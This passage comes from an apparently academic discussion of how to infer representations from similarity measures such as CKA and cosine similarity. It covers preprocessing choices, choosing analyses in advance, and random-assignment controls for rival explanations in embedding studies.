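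Across 204 pairs of image and language models, CKA's correlation with the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for another measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The conclusion about convergence therefore depends on whether one compares all distances or only nearest neighbours.

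Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that chance explains why wider models look more alike, because real embeddings are much more structured than random numbers. They suggest instead that wider models have more room to keep features apart. They also found that centring and normalising the vectors consistently raised agreement between models, and that agreement was higher for frequent words. Preprocessing and the choice of test words can therefore also affect the result.

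Fixing all these choices before seeing the results prevents researchers from picking the most favourable analysis. Feng and colleagues chose their embedding model and paraphrasing method in advance and used them unchanged on two further questionnaires. The paraphrases kept 84% of the original contrast in the first questionnaire, and 107% and 127% in the other two. This difference cannot come from adjusting the method to each questionnaire.

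A researcher who doesn't know in advance which layer is suitable can choose one using some of the items and test it on the rest. It also helps to report how the result changes with other reasonable choices. When Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla replaced Pearson with Spearman correlation, their map of agreement between people's brains hardly changed. CKA gave a similar map but made the lateral area look stronger relative to the early visual areas.

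A similarity measure chosen in advance can still be misleading, as uncorrected cosine similarity is when a few coordinates dominate a model's embeddings.

### Rival explanations that nobody has tested

The second step in inferring representation from similarity requires that no other difference between the items explains the result. Each control rules out one or a few such differences, and researchers can control only for differences they have thought of. Ethayarajh's random-word baseline was a sensible control in 2019, but it did not correct for the dominant coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel identified two years later.

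Random assignment can balance some differences that nobody has identified. Suppose a researcher tests whether embeddings distinguish the person who acts from the person acted on, and flips a coin to decide which of two nouns goes in each role. With enough sentences, the nouns in the two roles will then have about the same average frequency and token count, and will also be about equal on any unknown property.

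A coin-flip control cannot separate a word's role from anything that always accompanies that role. If all the sentences are active, for example, the person who acts always comes first, so the control cannot distinguish role from word order. Researchers have to notice this and add passive sentences, as Denning and colleagues did.
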